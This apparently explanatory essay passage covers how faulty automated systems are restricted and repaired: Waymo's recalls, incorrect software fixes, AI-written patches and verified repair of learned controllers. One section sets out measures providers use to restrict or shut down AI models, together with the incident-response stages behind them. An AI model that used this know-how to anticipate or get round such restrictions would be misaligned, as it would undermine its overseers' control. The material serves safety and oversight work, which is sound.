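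Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data to quote prices on Monday morning and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not review whether its other systems could send out wrong orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

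### Restricting an AI model

The provider of a language model can limit what the model does without changing its weights, much as Waymo limited where its cars could drive. O'Brien and colleagues arrange these "deployment corrections" in five groups:

- **Users.** The provider blocks particular people or organisations. It can also block everyone except an approved list, so that emergency services, for example, keep their access.
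- **Frequency.** It caps the number of requests per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications that run on the model.
- **Capabilities.** It filters outputs, shortens the text that the model can process at once, or prevents an agent from setting its own subgoals.
- **Uses.** It bars the model from high-stakes work, or cuts it off from tools such as a web browser.
- **Shutdown.** It withdraws the model from the market, cuts the power, destroys the model, or keeps it out of service until an independent review approves its return.

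A provider can combine these measures, but a targeted restriction works only while the provider can tell which users are safe. The plan includes two invented incidents as examples. In the first, a company raises its cap on requests, which makes a new kind of agent practical, and criminals and political groups start using it. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers whose work is critical to safety. In the second, attackers use a rival's leaked model to get past a company's filters faster than its staff can improve them. The company considers leaving approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could hack into those accounts, and withdraws the model completely.

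O'Brien and colleagues adapted a four-stage process from computer security. During preparation, the company decides what would trigger a restriction, who may order it, and what customers can fall back on. During monitoring and analysis, it watches how people use the model and passes serious cases to those who can act. Execution involves restricting the model, notifying customers and authorities, and switching to fallback systems. In recovery and follow-up, the company repairs and tests the model, restores the service, and reviews what went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly, and manual ones for cases that need deliberation or that the automatic triggers miss. Knight had technicians who could respond, but it had skipped most of the preparation.

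Shutting down a model does more harm as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many customers had come to rely on either. When thousands of businesses have built a model into their products, withdrawing it may break their applications, some will move to a competitor, and in certain industries people could die. O'Brien and colleagues worry that these consequences will make companies less willing to withdraw a model. They recommend contracts that warn customers that the provider may restrict the service, and fallback options prepared in advance.

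These measures work only for models kept on computers the developer controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most forms of containment, because anyone with a copy can run the model without filters or caps and the developer cannot switch it off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable."

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the framework developers had adopted by 2026. The individual restrictions were not new in 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues expected some staff at AI companies to know them already, and the GPT-4o case shows that developers do roll models back. The monitoring and planning needed to support these measures seem less developed. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the voluntary commitments that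 leading AI companies had made in July 2023 and found gaps in monitoring and incident response after release. That finding is early, but *AI Security Priorities* was still calling for tested playbooks in 2026, which suggests that the preparation stage had not become standard practice.

### When stopping is dangerous

O'Brien and colleagues point out that nuclear plants, lifts and stock exchanges all have emergency shutdowns. Even these systems need some care once stopped. A reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and a lift that stops between floors may have people in it. Some systems cannot stop safely until they reach another place or somebody else takes over the work.

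An aircraft in flight cannot stop until it lands, and switching off all its flight software could leave the crew with less control than the fault did, so containment has to be selective. On the 737 MAX, pilots could cut off the stabilizer's electric trim, which disabled MCAS but also took away the motor they normally used to adjust the stabilizer. An order to ground the fleet only helps aircraft that have not yet taken off. A crew two hours from a runway has to fly for those two hours either with the fault or without the affected function.

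A car can stop within seconds, but often in a bad place. Knudsen's app initially estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes to reach her. Suppose a car standing in a traffic lane has a 1 in 5,000 chance each minute of being hit by another vehicle. Over 54 minutes, the risk is about 1.1%. If driving for one more minute to a quiet side street carries a risk of 0.1%, even with a suspect decision rule, moving is about ten times safer than waiting. This comparison no longer holds if the fault makes that last minute especially dangerous, as it did when a pedestrian was trapped under the Cruise car, or if the side street is under water.

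Engineers who work on driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. A robotaxi should stop out of traffic, where riders can get out safely and recovery staff can reach the car. It has to find such a place under the same conditions that prevent it from continuing. The car in Atlanta had a plan for pulling over, but when it used the plan in a flood, it chose a flooded car park.

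Stopping a whole fleet causes the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2026, at least a hundred self-driving taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu halted abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor. The operator can direct the cars to park instead, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut, if there are enough places for them. Waymo's pause at 4 a.m. on 23 November was safer in this respect than the one at 11 a.m. five days earlier, because few people are travelling at 4 a.m. and the storm had not yet flooded the streets.

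A hospital can usually switch off a program that only gives advice, as the one in Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, but a program that does the work is harder to switch off because staff have to take over. Suppose a hospital's ordering agent places 400 orders a day and a clerk can place 80. On the day the hospital stops the agent, it needs five clerks who know the suppliers and the product codes. If it cut those jobs years ago, it may run out of drugs that the agent was ordering correctly.

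If the fault affects only one heart drug, the hospital can make the agent ask a pharmacist before each order for that drug and let it continue its other work. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the hospital may have to stop the agent entirely. The staff would then have to work without it, perhaps for the first time. The hospital can find out beforehand how well they manage by switching the agent off for an afternoon when nothing is wrong.

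## Why do some repairs fail?

In November 2025, Waymo sent its whole fleet a software repair to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. In June 2026, it sent the fleet another to keep them from driving into freeway construction zones. Similar incidents followed both updates. The school bus case is better documented, and its later incidents seem to have more than one cause.

### The school bus repair

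Waymo's cars have a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. They also have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, when a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the lights were still flashing or the arm was out.

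Waymo dates the failures to its release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event it later traced to this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and drove on too early. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and wrote a software change.

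On 30 October a safety committee at Waymo decided to send the change out as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The new software no longer ranks the duty to keep out of the way above the duty to stay stopped. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

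The Austin school district told NHTSA that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses five more times in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the rollout lasted until 17 November, but the district could not tell which version each car had. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo which version was in use in each incident.

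The later incidents are harder to explain that way. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had recorded 19 incidents by 19 November, when every car had the update, and four more by 23 January. Atlanta's total rose from six in early December to nine by late January.

The update probably did help in Austin. Before it, cars there broke the school bus law about 1.5 times a week on average, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The nine weeks from 19 November to 23 January included about three weeks of holidays, so the old rate would have produced about nine incidents in the remaining six weeks. If the rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer incidents would be about 5%. But the numbers are small, and the calculation assumes that Waymo's cars met school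 buses as often as before.

### Incidents outside the dates in the filing

Waymo's report describes a fault that began causing failures with the August release. But Atlanta's schools had reported six incidents "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* The August release cannot have caused any that happened in May. However, the district's total doesn't include the date of each incident, so May may only be when it started counting.

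An incident in May could have had the same cause as the later ones, since the rule against blocking buses already existed and the old predictions may occasionally have triggered it too. In that case, the November repair would cover it. Or the car may have failed for a different reason, such as not recognising the stop arm, which changing the priority between two rules would not fix. Videos of the six Atlanta incidents fit either explanation. They show cars slowing or stopping briefly and then continuing, and in at least three cases crossing a double yellow line to get around the bus.

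NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a news report from Atlanta about a Waymo car that stopped at first, then drove around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off. Early on, in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars had driven so many miles.

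The numbers of citations and incidents don't match well either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 19 November the two districts had recorded 25 incidents, including six in Atlanta, where police had sent Waymo a notice of violation and a $1,000 fine for each. About half of the known incidents therefore had another cause, fell outside those seven weeks, or produced no citation. The hotfix also contained "other enhancements" to how cars behave around school buses, which may have addressed some of the remaining incidents, but Waymo's filing doesn't describe these changes.

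A repair can fail because engineers stop looking once they find a good explanation. Waymo's engineers had found a real conflict between two rules, and it explained a rise in violations that began after a particular release. To check whether it explains all the violations, engineers can replay every recorded incident in simulation with the new software. If the simulated car stays stopped in 12 cases out of 25, the other 13 still need to be diagnosed.

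### The incident of 12 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes in detail one incident that happened after the repair. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

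Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The November repair concerned what a car does when its software classifies it as blocking a bus. On East Oltorf Street, the car had correctly stopped and was waiting when a person gave it the wrong information, so the repair could have worked as Waymo intended and still made no difference.

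Software could have changed the outcome in other ways. The simplest is a rule that the car stays put as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. But a car asks because it is unsure, so Waymo would have to decide how sure the car must be before it ignores a person. A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose the car thinks there is a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants give the right answer 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

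0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

The car should wait, because waiting usually takes less than a minute and driving on carries a 16% chance of passing a bus that children are boarding. If the car's initial estimate had been 10% instead of 90%, the same "No" would have lowered it to about 0.2%, and driving on would be reasonable. A car that treats every "No" as final ignores the evidence behind its initial estimate.

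Waymo could also ask a second assistant whenever an answer contradicts the car's cameras. With the same numbers, two independent wrong answers would be very rare. But if the video is blurred or begins too late, both people may make the same mistake, so better video may help more than a second opinion. The NTSB is still investigating why the assistant answered "No". Poor video, a confusing question and an inattentive employee would each need a different correction.

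NHTSA had asked about this part of the system nearly six weeks earlier. The first question in its December letter was about what remote assistance does around stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide whether the car may proceed.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved, and it repeated the request in January. This would have worked without any diagnosis, because a parked car cannot pass a school bus, whether the fault lies in its software or with an assistant in Michigan. Waymo would have lost much of the working day, but it could have reduced that loss by having its cars avoid only the streets on bus routes during those hours.

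### "No citations since March"

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a completed recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had collected happened after the remedy date. The agency also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

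The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo received 12 citations in the roughly seven weeks before and during the rollout, and about 35 school weeks passed between the end of the rollout and the recall query. At the earlier rate, even an update that prevented 70% of the failures would have left about 18 in that longer period. NHTSA's finding does establish that the failures continued, which is enough reason to ask whether the recall was adequate.

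Waymo's answer is weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires a camera or an officer to record the violation and somebody to act on it. The first event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation, and the company knew of it only from monitoring its cars. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could publish how often its monitoring has detected a car passing a stopped bus since March, along with how many buses its cars met.

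Waymo has also claimed that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. That is plausible, since five human drivers passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street. A car can still have the fault that the recall was supposed to remove even if it is better than those drivers. The comparison helps a regulator judge how dangerous the remaining failures are, but it doesn't help an engineer find their cause.

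Nobody has yet shown publicly whether the original conflict between rules still causes violations, or how many of the later incidents involved remote assistance. Waymo may have solved the problem with changes it made around March, which is consistent with its statement. Showing that it did would require knowing how many times its vehicles encountered buses, and the number would probably need to be large.

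### The freeway repair

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The first recorded construction-zone failures came the following spring. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures to make its cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

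That May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo when it entered a construction zone. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighborhood.

On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found the root causes. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and on 16 June it began updating them. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered a construction zone anyway.

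According to the filing, freeway driving resumed on 25 June, but the update did not reach every car until 29 June. Waymo could have limited freeway trips to the updated cars during those four days. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* dates the gradual return to late July, perhaps because passengers returned to the freeway later than the cars did.

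The failures returned in the autumn, with eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The last three came three days after Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive in order to reduce this risk. Regulators paid most attention to an incident on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

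The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that people can clear debris or work on the road ahead. Those people may believe that no traffic is coming.

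California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless cars there an "imminent hazard". The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service in its other markets too. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

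The second freeway recall, filed on 19 November, covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Until Waymo has a remedy, it is guarding against closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways.

We can't tell from the available numbers whether the June update reduced the failure rate. Waymo listed 13 events in about five weeks to 18 May and 11 in the six weeks to 9 November, but it has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period. It expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, so the rate per mile may well have fallen. The rate was still too high for the state of California, where workers stand in the closed lanes.

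The 13 spring events also gave Waymo's engineers only a few distinct closures to learn from. They took place on only three dates, because one closure can mislead every car that reaches it. The engineers could study those closures in detail, but the next one might look quite different. Suppose a lane closure can use any of four kinds of marker, by day or by night, and a car can approach it from a ramp, from the next lane or from behind a truck. That makes 24 combinations, without counting rain or missing cones. A correction based on three or four of them may leave many others as dangerous as before.

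Clubic, citing The Verge, reports a related explanation from Phil Koopman. He thinks Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to an "end-to-end" system, which learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. A familiar object in an unusual context can mislead such a system. This is an outsider's opinion, but it is consistent with what happened in May, when cars drove between cones. Engineers can add examples of those cones to the training data and still not know whether the system has learned that the cones mark a closed lane or only what those cones looked like.

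### When two rules conflict

According to Waymo's explanations of its incidents involving school buses and freeways, the cars followed a reasonable rule at the expense of a more important one. Near school buses, the reasonable rule was to keep out of the bus's way, and on freeways it was to avoid hazards.

A simple example shows how such a conflict can stay hidden. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 5 points to driving past a stopped school bus and 10p points to staying put, where p is the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The planner chooses the lower penalty, so it drives on when p is above 0.5. With the old predictions, p is about 0.2 near a stopped school bus, and the car waits. A new release changes the predictions, p rises to 0.7, and the car drives on, although nobody has changed how either penalty is calculated. A test of the new predictions alone might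 even show that they had improved on average.

Engineers can correct this in several ways. If they return to the old predictions, the car waits again, but the conflict remains and a later release could trigger it. If they raise the penalty for passing the bus from 5 to 8, the car drives on only when p is above 0.8. Failures become rarer but don't stop, so the repair can look successful for months. A strict order that always puts the duty to stay stopped first removes this particular conflict. Waymo's description of its remedy sounds like a strict order, though the company hasn't published how its planner works.

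Strict rules also cause problems. A car that must never pass a school bus with its stop arm out will wait behind a broken-down bus until a tow truck arrives. If an ambulance comes up behind, the car will block it, which the rule about priority vehicles was partly meant to prevent. Engineers may then add an exception for ambulances, but each exception gives the car another reason to pass a stopped school bus. The car may apply the exception wrongly, for example by mistaking the bus's own flashing lights for an emergency vehicle's.

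A strict order of priorities is harder to justify on a freeway. A car should almost never enter a closed lane, but if a truck is about to hit the car and the closed lane is visibly empty, entering may be right. The planner has to weigh the two dangers, and the result depends on how accurately it estimates them at 60 miles per hour. In its amended recall report to NHTSA on 2 July, Waymo wrote that its software updates "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones over other hazards, which suggests that it changed how the planner weighs these dangers.

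Checking for conflicts takes a lot of work because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Forty rules make 780 pairs and 9,880 combinations of three. Most pairs never matter, since a rule about parking seldom applies in the same place as one about freeway exits. But engineers who change one rule should at least test it against every other rule that can apply in the same place. They also need to repeat those tests when they change a prediction that the rules depend on, as Waymo did in August 2025.

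### How often fixes are wrong

Waymo's experience is not unusual for software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), the best-known study of the problem, examined corrections to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. It found that between 14.8% and 24.4% of sampled fixes for faults found after release were incorrect and affected users. Of the incorrect fixes, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Concurrency faults, such as the Therac-25 fault in Tyler, depend on the timing of program parts that run at once, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong.

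If one fix in five is wrong and each new attempt has the same chance of success, a fault needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. For concurrency faults, where 39% of fixes are wrong, the average is 1/0.61, or about 1.6. A company usually learns that a fix has failed when the system fails again, so a second attempt follows new harm and needs a new diagnosis. A manager who plans for one cycle of ten weeks will therefore need 20 weeks or more for about one fault in five, and for about two in five concurrency faults.

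The study examined human-written code in operating systems, so its results may not apply to autonomous cars. The true share of wrong fixes may also be higher, because the researchers could count only those that somebody had noticed. Other projects gave similar results. *An Empirical Study of Supplementary Bug Fixes* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2012) found that between 22% and 33% of the resolved bugs in parts of Eclipse and Mozilla had needed more than one attempt.

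*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) evaluates fixes by their coverage and disruption. A fix has good coverage if it handles every input that could trigger the fault, and low disruption if it leaves the program's other intended behavior alone. Waymo's freeway update apparently had poor coverage. A rule never to pass a school bus would be disruptive if it caused a car to block an ambulance.

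Poor coverage is common in computer security, where attackers look for whatever a fix has missed. Maddie Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, examined 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used in the first half of that year. At least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. In some cases the patch had blocked the route used in the known attack but left the underlying flaw in place. A large fleet of vehicles can encounter untested variants in ordinary driving, without an attacker searching for them, as when a construction crew arranges its cones in a way nobody tested.

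A fix can also address the wrong cause, as when AECL redesigned a switch in the Therac-25 that had probably not caused the overdose in Hamilton. Engineers can guard against this by reproducing the failure and then checking that it disappears with the change and returns without it. To reproduce the failure on East Oltorf Street, they would have to test people as well as a car, by showing assistants the video that the Michigan employee saw and counting how many also answer "No".

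Experience with the code matters too. In Yin and colleagues' study, people who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. An engineer new to a driving system may not know which fire department complaint led to its rule about priority vehicles. If companies record why each rule exists, including the incident behind it, the next person to change the rule can test the new version against that incident.

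### Patches written by AI

AI tools can now write a patch within minutes of receiving a description of a fault, but a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three AI tools had written for real faults in open-source programs. The benchmark counted 7.8% of the patches as correct even though they failed the developers' own, fuller set of tests. Of the patches that seemed plausible, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix, and more than a quarter of those were definitely wrong.

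METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of such programs to review AI patches that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, in some cases for style rather than correctness (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The patches came from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer models are better, so the figure probably doesn't reflect the current quality of AI patches. It still shows that the tests left a good deal of work for reviewers.

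Researchers have found it difficult to measure whether AI saves time overall. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in programs they knew well, and allowed AI tools for a random half. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR, which ran the experiment, reported in early 2026 that developers were probably faster with newer tools, but it could not give a reliable figure, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

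There is some evidence that the delay moves to review. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) reported that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes but took 91% longer to review each one. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and the teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways too. But one would expect this pattern. If a team can review 10 changes a week and AI raises the number written from 8 to 16, the backlog grows by 6 every week. An urgent safety repair can go to the front of the queue, but the reviewers who read it will still be tired.

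In the school bus case, developing the patch faster would have shortened only part of the delay. Waymo's engineers had a change ready by 30 October. The last car received it 18 days later, after final validation and a gradual rollout, both meant to catch a bad fix before it reaches every car. AI could perhaps have shortened the work in October by sorting through the recorded encounters with buses and finding the common pattern sooner.

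AI may be more useful for trying to break a patch than for writing one. A tool that generates thousands of lane closures, or tests a rule about buses in combination with every other rule, can find gaps in coverage that a reviewer reading the code would miss. Its results still depend on how well the simulator reproduces the relevant behavior, including a remote assistant's occasional wrong answers. If the same model writes both the patch and the tests, it may overlook the same situation in both.

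## How are learned controllers repaired?

Since a learned controller has no single line of code to edit, engineers usually correct it by adding examples of the failure to the training data and retraining it. This can change every weight, and the controller may then act differently in situations unrelated to the failure.

The new version can be better on average and still be dangerous in situations the old one handled safely. Suppose a fleet's old software misjudges 100 pedestrian crossings a week and the new software misjudges 60. If the old software handled 45 of those 60 correctly, the update has corrected 85 errors and introduced 45. A company that compares only the totals will see a 40% improvement and may not discover the 45 new errors until someone gets hurt.

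### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a regression of this kind a negative flip, and measure how often it happens:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all test cases

Researchers trained two copies of an image classifier, a network that names the object in a picture, from different random starting weights. Both copies were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If half of those differences are negative flips, where the old copy was right and the new one is wrong, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the pictures without improving overall accuracy. Retraining a controller can involve the same randomness, so some regressions may be unrelated to the examples that engineers added.

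A new model that copies the old one exactly has no negative flips, but it also repeats every error. Yan and colleagues therefore wanted the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty for each training example:

penalty = (α + β·c) × D

D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and engineers choose the weights α and β. In one test, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. A simpler method, which gives extra weight in training to the pictures the old model got right, barely helped in that test. On a second set of pictures, it raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%.

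A recent successor, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), deals with updates that add new categories. New categories tend to shrink the margins of old ones, where the margin is the amount by which the correct category's score exceeds the highest other score. A small shift can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. The method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and removes it afterward, so the network has to learn larger margins for the old categories. The negative flip rate, the share of pictures that the update changes from right to wrong, fell from 14.0% to 9.3% on one standard set of pictures and from 9.2% to 6.1% on another, with slightly fewer errors overall.

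Published rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides by the cases the old model got right rather than by all cases. Calculated that way, the 6.44% in Yan and colleagues' test would be 9.2%. A count of wrong answers can also miss some of the damage. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can reduce a model's robustness, its ability to stay right when somebody tampers slightly with the input.

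All these studies test one answer at a time. A controller acts many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. One negative flip may therefore be harmless, or it may put a car in a position where no later action can prevent harm.

### Retrain, block or patch

Retraining requires only data and computing time, and it works for any kind of network. However, it does not guarantee that the failure is gone or that nothing else has changed.

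A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would be unsafe, without changing the controller's weights. It resembles a fallback controller but may replace only a single action. Engineers can add a shield without knowing why the controller fails. But the faulty rule remains, so the shield must run for as long as the machine is in service. It also needs a model of the surroundings to judge which actions are unsafe.

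A local repair changes the rule itself, but only where it fails. This approach goes back to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021). Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the output is a linear function of the input as long as the same units are active. The effect of changing a weight is hard to analyse because the change can also alter which units are active. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore gave the network a second set of weights. The original set still determines which units are active, while the second set computes the output. If engineers change only one layer of the second set, the output depends linearly on the change. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can then find the smallest change that produces the required outputs, or prove that no change to that layer can produce them. The method works for a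 list of inputs and, with more computation, for whole regions of inputs.

The proof covers only the inputs that engineers specify. In the earlier example, a controller's braking force is a weighted sum of two features, "wet road" and "obstacle ahead". An engineer wants the force to rise by Δ for an obstacle on a wet road and to stay the same on an empty wet road. The only solution is to add Δ to the weight for "obstacle ahead", but the controller then also brakes harder for obstacles on dry roads. If the engineer also requires the force in that case to stay the same, no choice of weights meets all three requirements. Sotoudeh and Thakur call such losses on unspecified inputs "drawdown" and leave ways of limiting it to later research.

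One way to repair a learned controller is to add a patch outside its original weights. The patch raises the force by an amount Δ only when two particular features are both present, and leaves everything else unchanged. Engineers must know where the patch belongs, which in a moving system may not be where the failure appears.

### When the last action is too late

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruise-control problem as an example. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the following car's controller chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second. The car can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, so if the gap is closing at v metres per second, it needs v²/200 metres to avoid a collision.

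At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs 2 metres to avoid a collision under full braking. Suppose the gap is 3.5 metres and the controller lets the car coast. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 1.5 metres. The cars have not touched, so a shield that checks only one step ahead for a collision would have allowed the car to coast. The shield can still block the controller's next action, but no alternative can now prevent the crash, not even full braking. Only a change at 3.5 metres would have helped, because full braking there would have left 1.5 metres to spare.

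Kresse and colleagues call the states from which failure can no longer be avoided the "losing set". A shield that has a list of these states can block the coasting in time. In the cruise-control problem, a short formula gives the whole set. For more complicated systems, calculating the set may take too long, and for some broad classes of system no algorithm can calculate it in every case.

### How ReachECO works

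Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, finds the action to change without needing the losing set in advance. It works on controllers that divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues used networks of small lookup tables, which engineers can train in the usual way and then run as a digital circuit. A company would have to choose this kind of controller before training, since ReachECO cannot repair an ordinary neural network.

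ReachECO first calculates forward from boxes that together cover every state in which the system may start. For each box, it computes a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach one step later, and another that covers the motion in between. It splits the result along the borders of the cells, because the controller may act differently in each, and repeats the calculation for the next step. If all the boxes for one step lie inside the boxes for the step before, the system cannot reach any new states in later steps, and the controller remains safe indefinitely.

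A box fails if the motion from it can touch an unsafe state or end in a state that ReachECO has already proved to be lost. In the cruise-control example, a box with gaps of 1.4 to 1.6 metres at a closing speed of 20 would fail, because the cars may collide whatever the controller does.

ReachECO then searches backwards. It first tries other actions from the failing box. When none works, it returns to the box one step earlier, with gaps of 3.4 to 3.6 metres, and looks for two safe steps in a row. Full braking from there leaves a gap of 1.9 to 2.1 metres at a closing speed of 10, and a second step of full braking leaves 1.4 to 1.6 metres at a closing speed of zero. These two steps are a possible repair. If ReachECO had found none, it would have gone back another step and looked for three safe steps. The actions must be safe for every state that could follow, including unlikely ones. If every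 action from a box leads to a lost state, ReachECO adds that box to the losing set so that it does not search it again.

Repairs for different failures can conflict. For example, the car may have to steer left around an obstacle from one box and right from another box in the same cell, but the controller can take only one action per cell. ReachECO passes every safe continuation it has found for each failure to a constraint solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements, with priority given to solutions close to the original controller. If there is no solution, ReachECO goes further back in time for some of the conflicting boxes, to points when the system may still be in different cells.

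A patch changes where the system goes next, so the earlier forward calculation may no longer be valid. ReachECO repeats it from the first step that the patch affects, and any new failure starts another search. The process ends when the whole calculation succeeds or when ReachECO reports "unknown". The finished controller is

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q

where π₀ is the original controller, g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells, every correction is zero and the controller does exactly what it did before.

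If ReachECO returns a controller, Kresse and colleagues' proof holds for every starting state in the chosen region, for as many steps as the calculation covered. If it returns "unknown", there may be no repair among the actions it tried, or its boxes may have been so large that they included dangerous states the system can never reach.

### Results on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Before repair | After repair | Computing time |
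|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: avoid hitting the car ahead | Collisions in 12% to 33% of simulated runs | All 5 controllers certified | 2 seconds with the losing set supplied, 19 without |
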